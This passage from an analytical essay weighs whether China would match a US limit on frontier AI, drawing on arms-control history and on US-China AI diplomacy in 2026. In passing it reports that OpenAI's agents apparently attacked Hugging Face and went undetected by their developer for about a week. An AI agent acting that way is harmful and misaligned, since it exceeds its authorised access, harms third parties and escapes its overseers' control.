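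Neither China nor Russia carried out a known destructive anti-satellite test in the three years after the pledge. This could reflect quiet restraint, but such tests were already rare before the pledge. China had destroyed only one satellite, in 2007.

The American military relies on satellites more than any other. A missile that can destroy satellites is therefore worth more to China than to the United States, and so is the right to test it.

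### Cases that involve China

China stopped nuclear testing on 30 July 1996, the day after its last acknowledged test, and signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September. The last American test was in September 1992, so China took nearly four years to match the American halt. It carried out seven tests in the meantime. After the first of these, in 1993, Clinton ordered preparations for an American test but did not carry one out.

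The delay lends some support to both readings of premise 2. China used the American restraint to finish developing its newer warheads, as opponents of unilateral limits would predict. But it then accepted a limit that left it with much less data than the United States, from 45 tests against more than a thousand. Pressure from other countries and the treaty negotiations in Geneva probably influenced that decision. Neither China nor the United States has ratified the treaty. American officials have since suspected China of conducting very small tests, which are hard to detect, and China denies it. Even so, China's last acknowledged test was over 25 years ago.

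China has been much less willing to limit the number of its nuclear weapons. In 1982 it told the United Nations that it would join in disarmament once the two superpowers had stopped testing and building nuclear weapons and halved their arsenals. By the mid-1990s the American stockpile had halved, but Chinese officials were asking for deeper cuts first. In 2019 and 2020 the Trump administration invited China to join the talks on replacing New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces. China refused because its arsenal was less than a tenth the size of either country's. It then expanded that arsenal from somewhat over 200 warheads, by American estimates, to about 600 in 2025. New START, whose inspections had stopped several years earlier, expired in February 2026.

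China's reason made some sense, since an equal reduction would have left it with almost nothing and a freeze would have made its inferiority permanent. Still, two countries accepted limits for decades while a third refused them and used the time to grow, which gives Americans who fear the same in AI a real precedent.

Gene editing is the only civilian case. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Chinese guidelines already forbade implanting such embryos but carried no criminal penalty, while many Western countries had stricter rules. Scientists in China and abroad condemned He, and in 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Since March 2021 implanting an edited embryo has been a crime in China, with a maximum sentence of seven years. Authorities cannot easily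 monitor every fertility clinic, and outsiders learned about He's work only shortly before he announced it.

China adopted a limit that other countries already had, on a technology in which it competes with them. But it acted after a scandal at home, and it gave up nothing of military value and little of commercial value, and laboratories may still edit embryos for research.

| First mover and step | Could others check? | Rival's response | How long it lasted |
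|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union stops nuclear tests, 1958 | Yes for large tests, poorly for small ones underground | United States stopped seven months later | 34 months |
| United States stops atmospheric tests, 1963 | Yes | Soviet Union followed within weeks; China and France refused | Still in force as a treaty |
| United States gives up biological weapons, 1969 | Hardly | Soviet Union signed a ban and secretly broke it | American restraint has lasted |
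| Soviet Union stops nuclear tests, 1985 | Mostly | United States refused | 18 months |
| United States withdraws short-range nuclear weapons, 1991 | Hardly | Soviet Union followed in eight days | Mostly lasted; Russian compliance disputed |
| Soviet Union stops nuclear tests again, 1991 | Mostly | United States followed in a year, China in about five | More than 25 years |
| United States stops destructive anti-satellite tests, 2022 | Yes | Allies followed; China and Russia refused | No announced end |
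| United States and Russia limit nuclear forces | Yes, during inspections | China refused and built more | Until February 2026 |
| Western countries restrict the use of edited embryos | Partly | China made it a crime after its own scandal | Since 2021 |

### What matching went with

Governments were most willing to match a step when they cared little about what they had to give up, as with nuclear artillery in 1991 and atmospheric tests in 1963. But the rival has to care as little as the country that moves first. Nixon and Harris each gave up something of little use to the United States, but a rival valued it more and kept it. A first mover naturally looks for something it can easily give up, and may wrongly assume that everyone else can give it up as easily.

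Ease of verification had less effect on whether rivals initially matched a restraint than one might expect. The Soviet Union matched the 1991 withdrawals almost at once, though neither side could verify them, while China and Russia refused an anti-satellite pledge that anyone with a good radar can check. Verification seems to have had more influence on what happened later. The most serious secret breach was of the biological weapons treaty, which had no inspections, and the dispute about the 1991 withdrawals has lasted because they had none either. Doubts about verification can also be a pretext, as the two responses to Gorbachev's test halts suggest.

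A leader also needs enough political support at home to show restraint. Kennedy needed the Joint Chiefs' support for the treaty and got it partly by still allowing underground tests. Gorbachev was strong enough in 1985 to stop testing for 18 months, but not to extend the pause indefinitely while the Americans kept testing. Bush could overrule his own officials in 1991 because the Soviet threat was fading. An American president who had just lost a war scare with China would find it much harder to go first.

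A shared fear of the same danger helped several times. By the late 1950s, radioactive fallout from more than 200 atmospheric tests was falling on people everywhere, including in the countries that ran the tests. The missile crisis frightened both superpowers, and the Soviet coup raised the danger that no one would control some warheads. But governments tended to remove the shared harm in whatever way least limited their rivalry. They ended fallout by testing underground, and the arms race continued. Something similar could happen in AI if the United States and China agreed on better containment for dangerous agents but kept racing to build more capable ones.

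Most of the nine cases behind these patterns involve nuclear weapons and the same two countries. They are also among the best known, and people tend to remember a gesture that led to a treaty better than one that a rival ignored. Several causes were present each time, so nobody can say how much the first move contributed. The cases do show that rivals sometimes match one-sided restraint, and China's own record includes both a match and clear refusals. But the cases can't be used to estimate how likely China would be to match an American limit on AI.

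### How AI differs

Stopping frontier AI development would mean giving up more than stopping nuclear tests did, because a country would lose its companies' sales and the economic benefits of the next models as well as military knowledge. China's reluctance to regulate research suggests that it takes this loss seriously. But commerce can also give the first country to restrict AI a way to influence foreign developers that Kennedy lacked with Soviet bomb designers. It can require them to follow its rules in order to sell there, as the European Union does.

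In 1958 each government owned its nuclear test programme and could stop it with an order. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 did not bind its competitors, and they gave Chinese officials no national policy to respond to. To restrict AI nationally, the United States would need a law or an agreement that covered every leading company. Beijing could act faster, but outsiders would find it harder to confirm that Chinese companies had obeyed.

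AI also changes much faster than nuclear weapons, so a fixed limit on training operations weakens as algorithms improve, while a ban on atmospheric explosions means the same today as in 1963. And a late response may be useless. The United States took seven months to join the Soviet test halt of 1958, and China took almost four years to follow a later American halt. By most estimates, a complete American stop of even seven months would use up all or nearly all of the country's AI lead.

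Osgood's advice would therefore favour much smaller steps. If the United States is six months ahead, all its companies could stop training more capable models for one month, let outside evaluators confirm it, and invite China to do the same. If China did nothing, the United States would lose about a month of its lead and could resume. But Osgood also wanted the first step to be impossible to dismiss. Beijing could not observe a pause in training as directly as a halt to atmospheric nuclear tests, and it might reasonably suspect that the companies had already planned a one-month break.

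## What Beijing says it wants, and what it has agreed to

In past arms races, rivals were most willing to match a restriction when they cared little about what they had to give up. China's response to an American limit on frontier AI would therefore depend partly on what its leaders want from the technology. The Chinese government has not publicly made superintelligence its goal, though some of China's largest companies have. Opponents of unilateral restrictions nonetheless usually assume that Beijing wants to be the first to build it.

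### Is the race an American story?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there is little evidence that the Chinese state is racing to superintelligence, though he accepts that some Chinese developers want to build it. Like Rendall and colleagues, he worries that Americans who act as if Beijing were racing may persuade it to start. In 2018, he and the philosopher Stephen Cave warned that talk of an AI race could hinder cooperation and lead developers to cut corners, even if nobody was racing yet. Transformer's history of industry lobbying supports his account of how the belief that China is racing spread, but it does not settle whether that belief is true.

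Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks the two countries are in a different kind of contest. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that technologies with many uses, such as electricity and the computer, shift power between countries by spreading through the economy, which takes decades. Germany led the world in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, yet the United States became the stronger industrial power. Ding says this was because the United States trained large numbers of ordinary engineers, who brought machine tools into one industry after another. Japan led in memory chips and consumer electronics in the 1980s but did not overtake the United States either.

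If AI follows the same pattern, getting the best model six months late matters little, and premise 4 is weak. Ding also found in a 2023 article that China ranks much higher on measures of innovation than on measures of how widely its firms adopt new technology. That would make China a less frightening rival than its models suggest. However, his cases all concern technologies that people had to install. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to install itself, and the history of earlier technologies such as machine tools can't show that he is wrong. Ding's work does explain why a government might concentrate on adoption without being naive about AI.

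China might refuse a limit even if it is not racing to superintelligence. A government that wants better models for its factories and hospitals would lose much more from a cap on all large training runs than from a ban on AI that improves itself without supervision, because it wasn't planning to rely on such systems. So if Ó hÉigeartaigh is right, China's likely answer depends heavily on how narrow the limit is.

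### What the government has published

In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Politburo, which leads the Communist Party, told officials to value the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng* and to guard against risks. The Chinese term can mean human-level AI or AI with many uses. Readers who think China is racing to build human-level AI take the first meaning, and sceptics take the second.

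Xi was clearer in April 2025, when he led a Politburo study session on AI. He wanted China to mobilise the whole country, master advanced chips and basic software, and emphasise practical applications. He also described AI's risks as unprecedented and asked for systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

The AI Plus plan followed in August 2025. The State Council, China's cabinet, wanted AI devices, agents and similar products to reach a penetration rate of more than 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. The plan sets these targets for use but has no equivalent target for how capable Chinese models should become. It also calls for research into basic theory and new model designs, so it does not concede the frontier to American laboratories.

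The government has also spent heavily. In May 2024 it launched the third round of its chip investment fund with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), and in January 2025 it launched a fund for AI companies with 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion). A country needs chips both to run AI in its factories and to train a superintelligence, so the spending is weak evidence of which of the two Beijing intends.

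Its behaviour over American chips is more revealing. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that the Cyberspace Administration had told ByteDance, Alibaba and other companies to stop ordering a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. A year later, Bessent said that Chinese customers had placed few orders for the H200, the best Nvidia chip they may buy under licence, because China was building up its own chip industry (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters via AsiaOne, 2026). A government that expected a decisive race to end in two or three years would probably buy every chip it could get. Beijing seems to have accepted slower progress now in return for not depending on the United States later. That is good evidence against an all-out sprint, though a government preparing for a long race would act the same way.

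When Xi addresses foreign audiences, he talks mostly about access to AI. According to The Daily Jagran (2026), he told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July that AI "should not be a solo performance by a single country" and that unequal access could create "new historical injustices". At a BRICS summit in New Delhi, he proposed a shared community for open-source AI. These proposals would help Chinese companies win users in poorer countries and make it harder for Washington to isolate China. Avoiding isolation may matter as much to Xi as any particular model.

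### Companies with larger ambitions

Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, set out a three-stage roadmap to superintelligence at the company's cloud computing conference in September 2025. In it, AI first learns from people, then acts for them using tools and software, and finally improves itself and surpasses them. The last stage is close to what Amodei calls recursive self-improvement, which he wants to slow down.

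Wu was speaking to customers and investors, and Alibaba's shares rose sharply that day, so the speech deserves the same caution as OpenAI's warnings about China. Alibaba planned to spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on AI and cloud equipment over three years, less than Meta's capital spending in 2025 alone. But Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, shared Wu's aim. He told the Chinese publication 36Kr in 2024 that his company's goal was human-level AI, and that its main problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

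| Text | What it states | What readers often infer |
|---|---|---|
| Politburo meeting, April 2023 | Develop "general" AI and guard against risks | China is aiming at human-level AI |
| Xi to the Politburo, April 2025 | Master chips and software, emphasise applications | China is mobilising for a race |
| AI Plus plan, August 2025 | More than 90 per cent adoption by 2030 | China is not interested in superintelligence |
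| Alibaba's roadmap, September 2025 | The company wants to build superintelligence | The government wants it too |

Each inference goes further than the text. People usually quote the government to argue that China is not racing, and companies to argue that it is. Judged by their companies, both countries are racing towards superintelligence. Their official plans differ, since China has a campaign to spread AI while the American plan of 2025 opens by describing a race for global dominance.

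The government's intentions may matter less for premises 3 and 4 than this dispute suggests. A dangerous system built by Alibaba would be just as dangerous if Beijing had not asked for it, and officials could take control of it afterwards. Those intentions matter a great deal for premise 2, because a government with no superintelligence programme of its own could stop a private one without giving up a national goal.

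A chip shortage could also make a country that wants to race look like one that doesn't. Chinese companies have far less computing power than American ones, so promoting applications makes sense for them whatever their leaders hope to build eventually. Only a change in chip supply would show whether the shortage or a lack of interest in racing explains this focus. If Chinese chip factories caught up and official plans still left out superintelligence, Ó hÉigeartaigh's case would be much stronger.

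Trump thinks the question is settled. He presents Xi as fully committed to AI, and unlike most sceptics he has talked to Xi about it. But his reports of Xi's views have changed quickly. On the morning of their 24 September White House summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and added, "That is China's position also", according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Later that day Xi said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) interpreted this as some openness to setting boundaries. Two months later Trump announced that Xi wanted guardrails.

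### Beijing's answer to the calls for a slowdown

Amodei published his essay on pacing on a Saturday, and Chinese officials responded that Monday. Asked about American talk of slowing down, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper good global governance of AI, Qi reports. The commerce ministry went further and called the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", according to Global Times, cited by Stan (2026) in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Stan points out that the ministry treated one executive's blog post as White House policy.

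Chinese officials were objecting to Amodei's remedy, and Guo's charge of fear-mongering did not mean that Beijing thought the danger was imaginary. On the same day, TC260 published its own warning about AI that improves itself.

The state-run China Daily objected that the American companies wanted "to blunt China's AI advance", win favourable policies at home and keep investors enthusiastic, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. The newspaper compared their proposed coordination to a club that had written its membership rules before announcing the guest list. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms commentator whom Stan cites, made the most specific criticism, which was that Amodei admits pacing will eventually need China's cooperation but also wants to restrict the chips, computing power and models that China can get.

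Xiang is right that these aims conflict, although Amodei's defenders can answer that the controls are a precaution in case cooperation fails. Some of the other criticism is weaker. One researcher told Global Times that the slowdown was a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not yet given them an overwhelming advantage. But OpenAI had by then stopped training runs that it badly wanted to finish, which suggests the slowdown was more than an excuse.

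This episode provides little evidence about how China would answer a fairer offer. Suppose, for illustration, that before September an observer saw a 50 per cent chance that Beijing would accept an equal, verified limit. A government that would never accept any limit was certain to denounce Amodei's plan. A government that would accept an equal limit was also very likely to denounce the plan, say with a probability of 90 per cent, because it was unequal. The denunciation should therefore raise the observer's estimate of the chance that China would refuse an equal limit from 50 to only about 53 per cent.

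Beijing made no counter-offer, which is more telling. Neither ministry said that China would slow down if the United States removed its chip controls, or if both countries slowed equally. China Daily recommended cooperation "where neither can manage the consequences alone" and pointed to the planned dialogue between the two governments, but it did not propose that anyone develop AI more slowly. In a 12 November editorial, the newspaper complained that the United States was promoting AI cooperation while restricting high-technology exports to China.

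If China did set conditions for accepting a limit, it would probably ask for relief from the chip controls. That is the concession American supporters of pacing are least willing to make, since they rely on the controls to lengthen the US lead. Such a deal might still be worth having if the limit was strict and both sides could check it, but it would require people like Amodei to give up the protection they want in case the deal failed.

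### Chinese scientists who want limits

Several of China's best-known computer scientists have asked for joint limits that their government has never proposed. In March 2024, Chinese and Western researchers met in Beijing and agreed on "red lines" for AI. Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, signed their statement, as did Hinton and Bengio. The red lines would forbid AI from copying or improving itself without explicit human approval and help, seeking undue power, helping people design weapons of mass destruction, or deceiving its makers.

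The rule on self-improvement comes close to limiting the pace of development, but a laboratory could let AI do most of the research and still comply if its staff approved each step. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese search company Baidu, later supported a stronger limit by signing the Future of Life Institute's statement against superintelligence.

These scientists do not speak for the government, and an American opponent of restrictions can fairly question how much their signatures would count in a negotiation. But prominent Chinese citizens rarely campaign for years on a subject their government considers hostile to its interests, and Yao's group met in Beijing. Their campaigning suggests that the government is willing to let the idea of joint limits circulate. It also means that some people close to Chinese policymaking already understand the arguments for a limit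 and could help design one.

### From nuclear weapons to an incident channel

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised concerns about misuse, and the Chinese complained about export controls. Six months later, Biden and Xi affirmed in Peru that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this statement in their published accounts of the meeting. The statement was not a treaty, and neither side could inspect the other's command systems.

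Neither side gave up much, because no nuclear power is known to want a machine that can start a nuclear war by itself. Still, China's agreement was not guaranteed. In September 2024 it had declined to endorse a declaration with a similar clause at an international conference on military AI in Seoul, so it was evidently more willing to accept the principle in a deal with Washington than in a document with dozens of signatories. (Neither country signed the declaration at the next such conference, in Spain in February 2026.) China's differing responses slightly support the view that its refusal to join a general appeal is weak evidence about what it would accept directly from the United States.

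Talks resumed under Trump. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the two countries agreed at the Beijing summit in May 2026 to start a new round of discussions on AI safety. Former American officials told Chow that such talks would also help Washington learn about Chinese advances and weaknesses. That knowledge would help a government that wanted to slow down while staying ahead.

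At the September summit, the U.S. and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents, according to a White House fact sheet described in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The White House also said that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese press has generally continued to call it AI.

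The incident channel could be useful even between governments that are racing. If agents like those that attacked Hugging Face broke into a Chinese bank, Beijing might suspect an American cyberattack and retaliate. A message that a company had lost control of its agents might prevent this, if Chinese officials believed it. But Berkowitz says it is unclear which incidents are serious enough for the channel and what each side would have to report. An American laboratory would also have to tell its own government quickly, but OpenAI took about a week to discover that its agents were probably behind the Hugging Face attack.

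### What happened in Shenzhen

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that he warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries.

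Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions, but his wording varied. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should start without a human. The first version would cover a drone choosing one target among many, while the last might require only that a general approve the campaign. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* raises the same question of whether a commander must approve each strike or only the whole operation.

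VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement does not appear in any written statement from the meeting. According to the Xinhua account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should work together against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. The account does not mention weapons or military operations. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance. Bessent may be describing the conversation accurately, but a promise that only the other side has reported is much easier to abandon than one that both sides have published, as they did with the nuclear understanding of 2024.

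Such a promise would be hard to keep under wartime pressure. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI to help it decide faster than its enemies. He thinks officers may come to rely on whatever the machine recommends unless they know in advance which decisions humans must make. Some readings of Bessent's words would allow a human to approve every recommendation within a second.

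On the day he met Xi, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence. A day later, at the White House, he said that he and Xi would do "some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR report, calls this a new move but adds that nobody had said what the guardrails would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply.

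Trump made the commitment sound smaller in an interview with NBC. According to HuffPost Greece's *Τραμπ: Μιλήσαμε με τον Σι για την Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, which relies on Reuters, he said that he and Xi thought guardrails were a good thing, at least minimal ones. Asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not got into definitions. His statements are consistent if he objects to international bodies but would accept a private arrangement with Xi. But guardrails must control something to be useful, so he will eventually have to give up part of what he said in Shenzhen or make the guardrails very weak.

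| Date | What the two sides agreed | Who has described it | What is still undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Humans control decisions to use nuclear weapons | Both governments | How to verify it |
| September 2026 | A regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | Both governments | What counts as an incident and what to report |
| November 2026 | Humans take part in major military decisions | Bessent | What counts as major and as taking part |
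| November 2026 | Joint guardrails | Trump | Their content, timing and enforcement |

None of these agreements limits the pace of AI development in either country, and neither government has publicly offered the other such a limit. Bessent told CNBC that the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition", and that American laboratories had to stay ahead because that was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the US government tightened the rules on renting chips to Chinese companies, a change Beijing opposed.

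This record gives limited support to both sides of the dispute over premise 2. No American president has proposed a joint slowdown, so China has not refused one, but China has not proposed one either. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026) that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but value AI so much as a means of competition that aggressive joint action is very difficult. So far the two countries have agreed only on steps that do not limit that competition.

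### The next meetings

The dialogue could produce something more substantial without limiting the pace of development. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, in Taiwan's United Daily News, reports that both sides had confirmed a second round for 27 November, after a first in September led by Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026), writing in the Chinese magazine Caixin, proposed that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. A common list of safety tests would delay neither country by much. If Beijing agreed to one and enforced it, China would for the first time have matched a restriction on frontier AI as part of a bargain with the United States, though this would not show that China would accept a pause.

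Trump and Xi are due to meet in Miami in mid-December, for the fourth time in 2026. According to AsiaOne, they will probably have to settle tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce there, which would leave less time for AI. A less ambitious agreement has already proved slow. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that the two militaries have been working on a memorandum about preventing accidents since at least September and have not finished it, partly because of disagreements within the American government.
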